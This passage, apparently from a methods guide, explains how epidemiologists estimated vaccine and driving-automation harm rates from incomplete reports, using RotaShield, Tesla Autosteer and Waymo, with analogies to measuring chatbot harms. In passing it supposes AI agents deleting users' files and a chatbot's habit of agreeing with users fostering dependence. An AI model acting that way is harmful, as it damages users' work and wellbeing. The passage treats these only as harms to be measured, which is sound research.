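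CDC also had early results from two places where researchers had looked for cases themselves. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, which insures and treats its own members, found nine infants with intussusception, three of them vaccinated. The rate after vaccination was 1.9 times the rate in unvaccinated infants when researchers counted all the time since the first dose, 3.7 times when they counted only the three weeks after a dose, and 5.7 times when they counted only one week. If a vaccine is dangerous for only a few days, counting the safe months that follow lowers the ratio. But with only three vaccinated cases, even the one-week figure had a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Researchers in Minnesota found a similar rate in the week after a dose, also from a handful of cases.

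None of this evidence was conclusive, but on July 16, 1999, CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so infants would lose little protection while researchers collected more data.

The announcement brought in many more reports. By the end of the year VAERS had 112, all for infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Vaccination had largely stopped in July, so few of the additional cases can have been new. Most were probably older cases that doctors and parents reported after hearing about the problem. A later paper with the same title, *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001), confirmed 98 cases, 60 of them within a week of vaccination. Chance could no longer explain the count, because the paper's highest estimate of the expected number was 16.

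### Comparing the mix of reports

CDC could compare reports with an expected number because it knew roughly how many doses infants had received and how common the illness was. When such figures are missing, drug-safety researchers often use disproportionality analysis. It is a case-only comparison that asks whether one kind of harm makes up a larger share of a product's reports than of other products' reports. Here is an invented example:

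| | Bowel obstruction | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 20 | 380 |
| Other vaccines | 100 | 19,000 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds in the first row by the odds in the second:

$$\text{reporting odds ratio} = \frac{20/380}{100/19{,}000} = 10$$

Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 16.3. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule, which flags such a pair when it has at least three reports and an interval entirely above 1. The example easily meets both conditions. Erwin, Braun and Niu (2001) applied this general kind of screening to the RotaShield reports in *Data mining in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*.

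Publicity can change the ratio without any change in harm. If newspapers warn about bowel obstruction and reports of it after the new vaccine rise from 20 to 60, the ratio rises to 30. If the publicity instead triples every kind of report about the new vaccine, the ratio stays at 10 because the extra reports cancel out.

The ratio depends just as much on the other reports. RotaShield also caused mild fever. If doctors sent in 3,420 reports of fever after the new vaccine, the vaccine would have 3,800 other reports instead of 380. Its ratio for bowel obstruction would fall from 10 to 1, hiding the more serious side effect. The same thing would happen if an older vaccine had already produced 900 additional reports of bowel obstruction. In an AI database, a developer that is often sued over copyright would have a lower ratio for self-harm than an equally dangerous competitor with no such lawsuits.

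Researchers can check for some of these problems. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends calculating the ratio before and after a burst of publicity, and repeating the analysis without the reports that may be masking an effect. It also tells researchers to read the individual reports, and advises against using the method to compare the safety of two products. The European Medicines Agency wants other statistical and clinical checks used alongside disproportionality analysis. Its *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* notes that the method has found many side effects earlier than other methods, though not every type of side effect.

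A newer guideline, READUS-PV, contains a 14-item checklist from 34 experts. According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, it covers how to write up a disproportionality analysis but not how to conduct one. A study could satisfy every item even if its ratio came entirely from publicity.

### Searching medical records for cases

CDC's own investigators had started work before the announcement, on May 27, 1999, when they knew of nine cases. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) reports their results. They compared 429 infants hospitalized with intussusception in 19 states to 1,763 matched controls. The odds ratio was 37 for the third to seventh day after the first dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.6 to 110.1. The risk stayed higher than normal until the 14th day, and rose less after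 the second dose.

Investigators searched medical records for infants with intussusception, whether or not anyone had reported them to VAERS. Infants with the condition need treatment and have a hospital record whether or not they were vaccinated. A vaccinated infant with intussusception was therefore about as likely as an unvaccinated one to enter the study as a case, which brings the reporting ratio close to 1. Investigators looked up vaccinations for both cases and controls.

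In *Population-based study of rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, Kramarz, France and colleagues (2001) used a cohort instead. They searched the databases of ten managed care organizations, which insure patients and arrange their care, for diagnoses of intussusception among 463,277 children. Of these children, 56,253 had received a total of 91,371 doses of the vaccine. The rate of intussusception was 25 per 100,000 person-years without the vaccine and 340 on the third to seventh day after a dose. After adjustment for age, the rate ratio for those days was 16.0 for all doses and 30.4 for the first. In the second and third weeks the ratio was still above 1, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

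Despite the size of the cohort, this result depends on very few infants. The five-day periods after the 91,371 doses total about 1,250 person-years, so a rate of 340 per 100,000 implies only about four cases. The confidence interval for the first dose is therefore wide, from 8.8 to 104.9. Agreement with the case-control study, which had 429 cases, makes the finding much more convincing than the cohort alone would.

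Database searches also produce false alarms. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), a summary of an expert workshop, reports that the search by Kramarz and colleagues initially found 67 cases and that medical charts confirmed only 60% of them. Suppose the researchers had not checked the charts, and false diagnoses had added 17 cases per 100,000 person-years in every period. The rates would have been 42 and 357 instead of 25 and 340, and their ratio would have been 8.5 instead of 13.6. Errors that are equally common in both groups can therefore make a real effect look much smaller.

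Researchers could also use the two studies to estimate how many cases VAERS had missed. In *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001) matched infants across the three sources by details such as birth date and vaccination date. This method, capture-recapture, uses the overlap between lists to estimate the probability that a case is reported. If a hospital search finds 60 cases and 30 of them also appear in VAERS, the estimate is 50%. This assumes that cases in the hospital search are no more likely than others to appear in VAERS.

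Verstraeten and colleagues identified 84 cases after vaccination in the 19 states between December 1998 and June 1999, and estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of such cases. VAERS held only 15 reports for the whole country on July 7, so at most 18% of the 84 cases could have been reported before CDC's announcement. The rest of the 47% were reported afterwards. Both percentages are well below 73%, the share of cases VAERS would have needed to receive for the early count to be consistent with a harmless vaccine.

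The rate ratio of 30 applied for only a few days to a rare illness, so it meant few additional cases. At 25 cases per 100,000 person-years, about 0.34 unvaccinated infants in 100,000 fall ill in any five days. A rate 30 times as high gives about 10 in 100,000. The workshop's expert panel reached a similar estimate of about one additional case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from one in 5,000 to one in 12,000. The manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999.

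Some researchers still doubted that RotaShield had increased the total number of cases, suggesting that it only brought forward an illness the same infants would have had later. If so, vaccinated infants should have had fewer cases than unvaccinated infants after the dangerous period. Murphy and colleagues found an odds ratio below 1 after three weeks, but they attributed it to confounding, because infants from better-off families were more likely to be vaccinated and already had a lower risk. CDC reported that a follow-up of the managed-care cohort found equal risk in both groups after 21 days.

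Supporters of the idea pointed to hospital admissions in ten states, which had risen by only 1%, or by 4% after allowing for an earlier decline. These totals can't settle the matter, because admissions vary from year to year and the expected rise was small. Murphy and colleagues estimated that vaccinating all infants would raise cases by 28%, but only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine, so the expected rise was about 3.6%.

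### Comparing each case with itself

Confounding by family income is hard to remove when investigators compare different infants, so Murphy and colleagues also analysed the cases alone. They used a self-controlled case series, which compares periods of time within the same person. This controls for anything about a person that stays the same, such as their genes, even if nobody has measured it (Bots, Brown and colleagues, *Core Concepts*, 2025).

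In an invented example, investigators follow 29 vaccinated infants with intussusception for 100 days after the dose. Ten fell ill in the five days from the third to the seventh, and 19 in the other 95 days. The rate ratio is

$$\frac{10/5}{19/95} = \frac{2 \text{ cases per day}}{0.2 \text{ cases per day}} = 10$$

If the vaccine had no effect and the risk stayed constant, we would expect only 1.45 of the 29 cases to fall in the five-day window. The calculation can be done without unvaccinated infants or a count of doses, but it is valid only if cases are equally likely to be found at all times. If doctors report 80% of cases in the five-day window and 20% at other times, a true ratio of 2.5 will appear as 10. Comparing people with themselves does not correct this bias, so the method is safest with cases from medical records.

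Bots and colleagues list several other conditions. The harm must happen at a known time, and the effect under study should be short-lived. The harm should also be rare, or at least one occurrence should not make another more likely. The analysis needs to adjust for anything else that changes over time, such as an infant's age. The harm should not affect later use of the vaccine, but an infant who has had intussusception may never receive the next dose. The harm also should not end the observation period, so the standard version of the method is unsuitable for studying deaths. Researchers have developed extensions for some of these situations. When there is only one dose, they can avoid the last two problems by starting the observation at that dose.

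A case-crossover design starts with the harm and looks back at what came before it, as in the comparison of telephone use before a crash with telephone use at other times. Bots and colleagues describe a Hong Kong study of whether the antibiotic clarithromycin can trigger heart attacks. For each patient, the study compared use of the drug in the 14 days before the attack with use in 100 other 14-day periods.

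Suppose each patient has one earlier period for comparison. If 24 patients took the drug just before the heart attack but not in the earlier period, and 8 did the opposite, the odds ratio is 24/8, or 3. Patients who took it in both periods or neither do not affect the result.

This design assumes that use of the drug has no trend. If twice as many people took it in the later period for unrelated reasons, we would expect an odds ratio of 2 even if the drug were harmless. Investigators can measure the trend in people who had no heart attack. If 16 of them took the drug only in the later period and 8 only in the earlier one, the trend accounts for a factor of 2, and the corrected odds ratio is 1.5. The correction works only if use grew equally fast in both groups.

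Later studies of rotavirus vaccines have combined these methods. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* used records from three health plans from 2004 to 2011, which covered 507,874 first doses. The researchers found possible cases through diagnostic codes and checked them against medical records. Their main analysis compared vaccinated infants with themselves at different times, and a second used a cohort that included unvaccinated time.

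### Applying the methods to AI

The RotaShield studies needed dated records of exposure and a way to find cases of harm regardless of exposure, and AI investigators would need both too. Developers' logs could show which version of a model each person used, and when. To find cases, investigators might include every hospital admission for self-harm in one region, whether or not the press had covered it or anyone had blamed a chatbot. They could then ask those patients, and a sample of users from the same region, for permission to see their chat histories.

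If investigators instead run detection software over all the conversations, people who don't know which model wrote each answer should check what it finds, just as the diagnoses of intussusception were checked against doctors' charts. The software might detect dangerous advice more easily in one model's style than in another's, which would make the rate ratio too high or too low.

Self-controlled methods suit harms that happen at a precise time, such as an AI agent deleting files. Investigators could compare days when a programmer used an agent with the feature to days when the same programmer used one without it. But a programmer who loses files will probably stop using that agent, just as parents may refuse a second dose. A case-crossover study avoids this problem by looking only at use before the loss, but AI use grows quickly, so investigators would have to correct for the trend.

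A vaccine dose has a clear date, and the danger from RotaShield was concentrated in a few days, whereas a training feature is present in every conversation. If a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users makes someone dependent on it over six months, no single conversation marks the start, and investigators would not know which days to compare. Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty with slow illnesses. CDC considered RotaShield's effect detectable because a distinctive illness followed soon after the dose, at a rate of about one case per 10,000, and said disorders with a delayed or gradual onset were harder to study.

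The studies established that RotaShield caused intussusception, but Peter and Myers considered it unclear whether vaccines made from other rotavirus strains would too, and researchers had to study the later vaccines separately. Similarly, comparing two chatbots could show that one causes more harm without showing whether the training feature is responsible, because the chatbots also differ in other ways.

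## Tesla Autosteer and crash rates with missing mileage

In October 2015 Tesla released Autosteer, which keeps a car centered in its lane, as a software update for cars that customers already owned. Autosteer is one of several driver aids that Tesla sells together as Autopilot. Comparing the same cars before and after an update avoids many of the differences that come with comparing two products. Autosteer is a deployment feature, but researchers could use the same comparison for a chatbot whose developer changes how it trains the model.

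NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, made this comparison after a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016. Its *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the investigation, reported that the crash rate fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, counting only crashes in which an airbag inflated. It did not give the number of crashes or miles. Tesla was still citing the finding in 2018, after another driver using Autopilot died in California.

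A data-analysis company in Maryland sued for the data and obtained them in November 2018. Its report, Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), reconstructs the calculation. The 43,781 cars had 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it:

$$\frac{86}{64.8} = 1.33 \text{ per million miles}, \qquad \frac{192}{235.9} = 0.81 \text{ per million miles}$$

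The rate ratio is 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.79), a 39% fall in the crash rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but the mileage data were incomplete.

### Crashes without miles

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied two odometer readings, the last one before installation and the first one after. NHTSA counted the miles up to the first reading as "before" and the miles from the second reading onwards as "after", and left out the miles in between. If the first reading was missing, NHTSA counted no earlier miles for that car but still counted any earlier crash.

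| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| Other combinations | 135 | 0 | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 |
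| All cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

(The negative mileage comes from 11 cars with no final reading, for which NHTSA subtracted the later reading from zero. It is too small to matter.)

NHTSA apparently assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither mileage reading had Autosteer from the day of sale. Three of them crashed before installation, so the assumption was wrong for at least those three. The 14,260 cars with only the later reading are a bigger problem, because they had 15 crashes before installation. They must have been driven during that period, but NHTSA counted none of those miles.

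Together these two groups added 18 crashes and no miles to the period before installation, and 120 million miles with relatively few crashes to the period after it. The remaining cars had 68 crashes in 64.8 million miles before installation and 114 in 116 million miles after it, or 1.05 and 0.98 crashes per million miles. That is a fall of 6% rather than 39%, and the confidence interval for the rate ratio (0.69 to 1.26) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

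Even that comparison leaves out the miles driven between readings in the 8,881 cars that had a gap. Quality Control Systems calculated that these missing miles were 2.6 times the cars' counted mileage before installation, which makes them about 58 million. Using only the counted miles, the cars' crash rate fell from 1.59 to 0.71 per million miles. If half of the missing miles were driven before installation and half after, each period gains 29 million miles, and the rates become 0.70 before and 0.49 after. The earlier rate changes more because that period had far fewer counted miles. The apparent reduction shrinks from 55% to 30%.

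Nobody knows how many of the missing miles were driven before installation and how many after, so the worst-case bounds used earlier for incidents that name no chatbot apply here too. The rate ratio for the group is 0.23 if these cars drove all 58 million miles after installation, and 1.6 if they drove them all before. Quality Control Systems found that most of the gap belonged to cars with very little counted mileage before installation, and argued that NHTSA had therefore missed many earlier miles. That is plausible, but the readings can't confirm it.

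Modest assumptions remove the 39% fall in the crash rate for the whole fleet. If each period is given half of the gap in mileage, and each of the 14,260 cars with only a later reading had driven 2,000 miles before installation, the rates become 0.70 before and 0.72 after. The 2,000 miles is an invented figure, because the data contain no lower limit on these cars' earlier mileage, and some may have received Autosteer almost as soon as they left the factory.

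Investigators could make the same mistake with chatbot logs. When a developer moves users to a new model over several weeks, the logs may not record which model answered during those weeks. If investigators drop those conversations but attribute the harms from the same weeks to the old model, because the users started on it, they will overestimate the old model's harm rate and make the new training look safer than it is. Dropping both the harms and the conversations from those weeks would at least keep the two counts consistent.

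### The cars with complete records

For 5,714 cars, the two mileage readings were identical, so the mileage at installation is known. Their crash rate rose 59% after installation, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This result has attracted nearly as much attention as NHTSA's and needs the same scrutiny.

The rate ratio of 1.59 is based on 32 crashes before installation and 64 after, and its confidence interval, 1.04 to 2.43, only just excludes no effect. The cars make up 13% of the fleet but 65% of the counted miles before installation, so they are not a random sample and had typically been on the road longer than the rest. Whatever led Tesla's systems to record one exact reading only for these cars may also be related to how or where people drove them.

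Quality Control Systems also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for these cars' mileage, and it gave an odds ratio of 2.4 for an airbag crash with Autosteer. This figure is less reliable than the simple rates. There were twice as many crashes after installation as before, over 26% more miles, so adjusting for mileage should lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.6. It rose instead because, in the model, cars that drove further were less likely to crash. Quality Control Systems acknowledged that this was odd and suggested that a crash may take a car off the road for repairs, which lowers its mileage. The company also said it could not judge whether the data were trustworthy.

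The whole increase could also have come from the way cars were selected, because the data include only cars that eventually received Autosteer. A car destroyed in a crash before the update is missing, along with its crash, while a car destroyed after the update is counted. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a car had to survive the earlier period to enter the study. Of the 86 cars that crashed before installation, 83 went on to drive again with Autosteer. In the group with complete records, 19 missing cars would be enough to make the two rates equal. The same omission makes NHTSA's crash rate before Autosteer too low, which partly offsets the error from the missing miles.

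Other driver aids also complicate the comparison. According to *Reality check* (2018), a report by IIHS, a US road safety research institute, Tesla switched on forward collision warning in January 2015 and automatic braking in March 2015. Some of the miles before Autosteer were therefore driven without automatic braking, while all of the later miles were driven with it, which would make Autosteer look safer than it was. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, had raised this objection to NHTSA's figure as early as 2017. NHTSA could have checked for this effect by asking Tesla about cars of the same models and years that never received Autopilot. If their crash rate had also fallen, Autosteer could not have been the cause.

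Neither figure is a crash rate for miles driven with Autosteer on. NHTSA noted in a footnote that it counted all miles after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Suppose drivers used Autosteer for 20% of their miles and the risk per mile was otherwise the same. Even if Autosteer prevented every crash in those miles, the overall rate would fall by only 20%, about half the drop NHTSA found. To raise the overall rate by 59%, Autosteer would have to make those miles four times as dangerous. Either result is hard to explain by Autosteer alone unless drivers used it for much of their driving.

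A training feature is always on, so this dilution takes a different form for chatbots. Some users stay on the old model after a developer releases a new one. A study that classifies everyone by the release date will count these users' conversations as use with the feature, and will therefore underestimate the feature's effect.

### Insurance claims

Insurers know how long they have covered each car, so they can calculate claims per insured year without odometer readings. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compared Model S claims from before and after October 2015. IIHS reports that claims for damage to the driver's own car fell by 13% once Autopilot was available. Claims for injuries and for damage to other people's property did not change.

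This comparison's baseline was better than NHTSA's in one respect, because HLDI used only the nine months after Tesla had switched on collision warning. But Autopilot was an optional purchase, and HLDI could not tell which cars had it or whether it was on. If half the cars had it, a 13% fall across all of them would mean a 26% fall in those with Autopilot. Claims also include many minor accidents in which no airbag inflates. The insurance data therefore don't directly contradict either crash-rate figure, but they provide little support for an effect as large as 40% or 59%.

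Claims per insured year can also mislead when people drive more or less than average. HLDI (2016) compared electric cars with similar conventional ones. The Nissan Leaf had 13.6% fewer collision claims before adjustment for mileage and 6.8% fewer after it, while the Tesla Model S had 31.3% more before and 36.9% more after. If Autopilot led owners to drive more, claims per year could also rise without any change in claims per mile.

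Later insurance data covered more manufacturers. In Cyprus Mail's *tesla rivals get low marks for automated driving technology* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey said that vehicles with assisted-driving systems showed no reduction in claims compared with vehicles without them. By then IIHS had evidence that automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end collisions, so this braking is a strong confounder in any study of Autosteer.

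### How NHTSA and Tesla replied

In May 2018, before the reanalysis appeared, NHTSA called its work a "cursory comparison" that did not assess whether Autosteer was effective (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had wanted to know whether crash rates were higher with Autosteer, which might have justified further investigation. A rough calculation is reasonable for that purpose, but missing earlier miles make the crash rate before Autosteer look too high, which could have hidden a real increase.

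When the reanalysis came out, Claims Journal (2019) reported only that NHTSA was reviewing it "with interest". In Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit*, Tesla objected that the analysis had dismissed all but 5,714 of the cars and represented about 0.5% of the miles Teslas had driven by then. Randy Whitfield, the president of Quality Control Systems, answered that the report accounted for all 43,781 cars. He was right about that, and the miles Teslas drove after 2016 don't affect whether NHTSA calculated the earlier rates correctly.

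Tesla also pointed to its own newer figures. According to Claims Journal, these showed one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 1.6 million miles without it in the last quarter of 2018, a rate ratio of 0.55. These figures do measure use, but Tesla designed Autosteer for highways. If highways have half as many crashes per mile as other roads, and drivers use Autopilot for all their highway miles and no others, the ratio will be 0.5 even if Autopilot has no effect on crashes.

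Tesla has since estimated separate US averages for highways and other roads. It divides the national crash rate between them using the proportions in its own manually driven cars, and those proportions may differ for other makes.

### Driverless cars with known mileage

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its driverless mileage by city and year, so researchers can carry out a cohort study without guessing how far the cars drove. Such a study compares the driverless car, as a whole system, with human drivers.

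Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, summarises two of the several such studies by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The first, from 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes and an 80% lower rate of crashes with any reported injury. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles, divided the crashes into eleven types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

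*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most detailed study from outside the company. It was published by IIHS, which auto insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (rate ratio 0.32, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

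The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because the mileage comes from figures that Kusano and colleagues published and the crash reports come from the company, which must file them under a federal order. But the result would hold even if the published mileage were much too high. The two crash rates would be equal only if Waymo's cars had driven 16 million miles, less than a third of the published figure.

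### Choosing the human drivers

A human benchmark should show how often people would have crashed if they had driven the same miles. Teoh and colleagues matched the urban area and years of Waymo's driving. They excluded interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in that period. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would probably have made human drivers look safer than they are on the roads Waymo used.

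Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The overall human rate of 4.06 gives most weight to the places where people drive most, not where Waymo drives most. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a benchmark of about 3.8 per million and a rate ratio of 0.33, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference.

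Where a fleet drives within a city matters more. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco that first operated in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into denser areas, and the human crash rate where it drove was over 30% above the county average. If the human rate for Waymo's San Francisco driving were 30% higher than the one Teoh and colleagues used, Waymo's crash rate there would be 50% below the human rate instead of 35%.

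The time of day has a similar effect. Official figures don't divide human mileage by hour, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, added traffic data from a private company. They found that people driving at the same places and times as Waymo's fleet would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average crash rate, because the fleet does more of its driving late at night and in dense areas. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury was 82% lower than this adjusted benchmark. Compared with the unadjusted average, the reduction would have been roughly 69% to 75%.

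All the researchers on both papers work for Waymo, and both adjustments favor the company, which is a reason for others to repeat the work. Crashes are more common at night, though, and Teoh and colleagues did not adjust for time of day, so their estimate probably understates Waymo's advantage in this respect.

The right benchmark also depends on which human drivers are relevant. The average driver benchmark includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but a car that beats it could still be worse than a careful, sober driver. The age of the human-driven cars matters too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% lower than for all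 drivers and 86% lower than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver aids. Bodily-injury claims were 92% and 90% lower, respectively.

Researchers studying a training feature face the same choice of benchmark. Using the developer's current model shows what the feature adds. If the benchmark is an older model or a person without a chatbot, the result also includes the effects of everything else that has changed.

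### Crashes that people don't report

Waymo reports a much larger share of its crashes than human drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. The federal order then in force required Waymo to report even trivial contacts. If Waymo reports every crash and people report half of theirs, the reporting ratio is 2, and a Waymo car that is twice as safe as a human driver will appear equally dangerous.

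Waymo looks even worse in the raw reports, which include 372 of its driverless crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 1.8 times the human rate of 4.06.

One way to correct for this is to add the missing human crashes. If half go unreported, the true human rate is 8.1 per million and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.92. Kusano and colleagues have used corrections of this kind. Teoh and colleagues point out that the method assumes unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones in Waymo's reports. Many of Waymo's are probably too minor for a person to remember as a crash, in which case 0.92 is too high.

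Teoh and colleagues removed the minor Waymo crashes instead. They read the description of every crash in the federal data, from all companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors because ordinary cars don't have them. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any crash that all three judged differently. Of 736 crashes, they coded 80 as reportable and 79 as possibly reportable, and they counted both.

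These judgments change the size of the result but not its direction. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes, 25 are definite cases and 39 are possible ones. Counting only the definite cases would give a rate ratio of 0.12. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of reports, and the model classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in that proportion, to 79, the ratio would be 0.39.

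Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the reportable crashes, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative. But those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. This weakens the claim that the coding was too strict on Waymo, though it doesn't show that it was too lenient, because police may be more likely to attend a minor crash when one of the cars has no driver.

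Researchers can avoid most of these judgments by counting only crashes that people almost always report, such as those in which an airbag inflates. This leaves fewer crashes to analyze, which matters less as mileage grows. Scanlon and colleagues studied 127 million miles and found a rate of airbag crashes 86% lower than the matched human benchmark.

Counts of injury crashes have a different bias, because a driverless car can be empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. Part of the reduction in injury crashes, which is also 81%, therefore comes from having fewer people to injure. This may benefit a city, but it is weak evidence of how well the car drives.

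The published mileage isn't broken down by version of Waymo's software. To test whether a change in training made the cars safer, researchers would need to know how many miles each version drove in each city and which version was driving in each crash.

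## Comparing automated-vehicle crashes with human crashes when mileage is unknown

Since 2021, US companies have had to report their automated vehicles' crashes to NHTSA, but few besides Waymo publish their driverless mileage. Researchers therefore have thousands of crash reports but usually don't know how many miles the vehicles drove. Some have compared the circumstances of automated and human crashes instead of their rates. A researcher with a database of chatbot incidents and no usage figures faces the same problem, although the crash studies compare whole driving systems with human drivers and so can't isolate the effect of a training feature.

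### What companies have to report

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires 106 named companies to report a crash if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The order does not require owners or drivers to report.

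NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed the crash-reporting criteria, effective June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describes the earlier criteria.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated driving, serious crashes | Death, hospital treatment, airbag, tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist involved | Nearly the same, but a vehicle must have struck the pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist |
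| Automated driving, other crashes | All crashes with injury or property damage | Damage above $1,000, or any damage if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
| Level 2 driver assistance | The same serious crashes as for automated driving | The same, without tow-aways |

The amendment also ended most cases of several companies reporting the same crash, and it gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

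These changes can look like a change in driving. Suppose a company's vehicles have 100 minor crashes a year. In 80 of them another driver hits the automated vehicle, and in 20 the automated vehicle hits something. Suppose also that the damage is below $1,000 in half of the 80. The company used to report all 100 crashes and now reports 60. The number of reports falls by 40%, and the share in which the automated vehicle hit something rises from 20% to 33%. An investigator comparing crash reports from before and after a June 2025 software update could mistake both changes for effects of the update.

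The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning system for safety defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. According to the agency, adding mileage would change the order's focus and create more work for companies, and NHTSA can request mileage when it investigates a particular defect. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so whether to require mileage may come up again.

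Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential. This is as serious a problem for a study of a training feature as the missing mileage, because investigators would not know which crashes involved the feature.

### Which crashes companies know about

A company has to report only the crashes it learns of, whether from the vehicle's data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. An operator of driverless taxis watches its fleet closely, so it will learn of almost every crash. The maker of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may not learn of a crash unless the car transmits data or the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public guide to the data, therefore warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

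A company can fail to detect even fatal crashes involving its own driver assistance system. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two such crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed that data collection to detect crashes.

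By late 2024, Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 reported fatal crashes, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data in real time. Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 crashes in which an airbag inflates. If one maker receives an automatic signal from 95 of them and the other learns of 20, the reporting ratio is 4.75, and the first maker's cars look almost five times as dangerous.

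Comparisons between automated driving and Level 2 assistance are also affected by differences in the reporting criteria and in what companies know about crashes. NHTSA expects about 5,400 crash reports a year for automated driving and 3,700 for Level 2 assistance, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 assistance and far fewer can drive themselves.

### When the controls are also crashes

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, tried to compensate for the lack of comparable mileage by matching each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California (the cases) to five human-driven-vehicle crashes (the controls). The controls came from the same place or a similar one within five miles, on the same type of road, and from the same day of the week and time of day. They used a statistical model to compare each case with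 its five controls on weather, light, type of collision, injuries and what the vehicle was doing before the crash.

These controls are also crashes, so the study is a case-only comparison with no sample of uneventful driving. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge that they are not comparing accidents with non-accidents. Yet they write in their abstract that automated vehicles' accidents generally have "a lower chance of occurring", and Scimex told journalists in a press summary, *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, that self-driving vehicles had fewer accidents in most situations.

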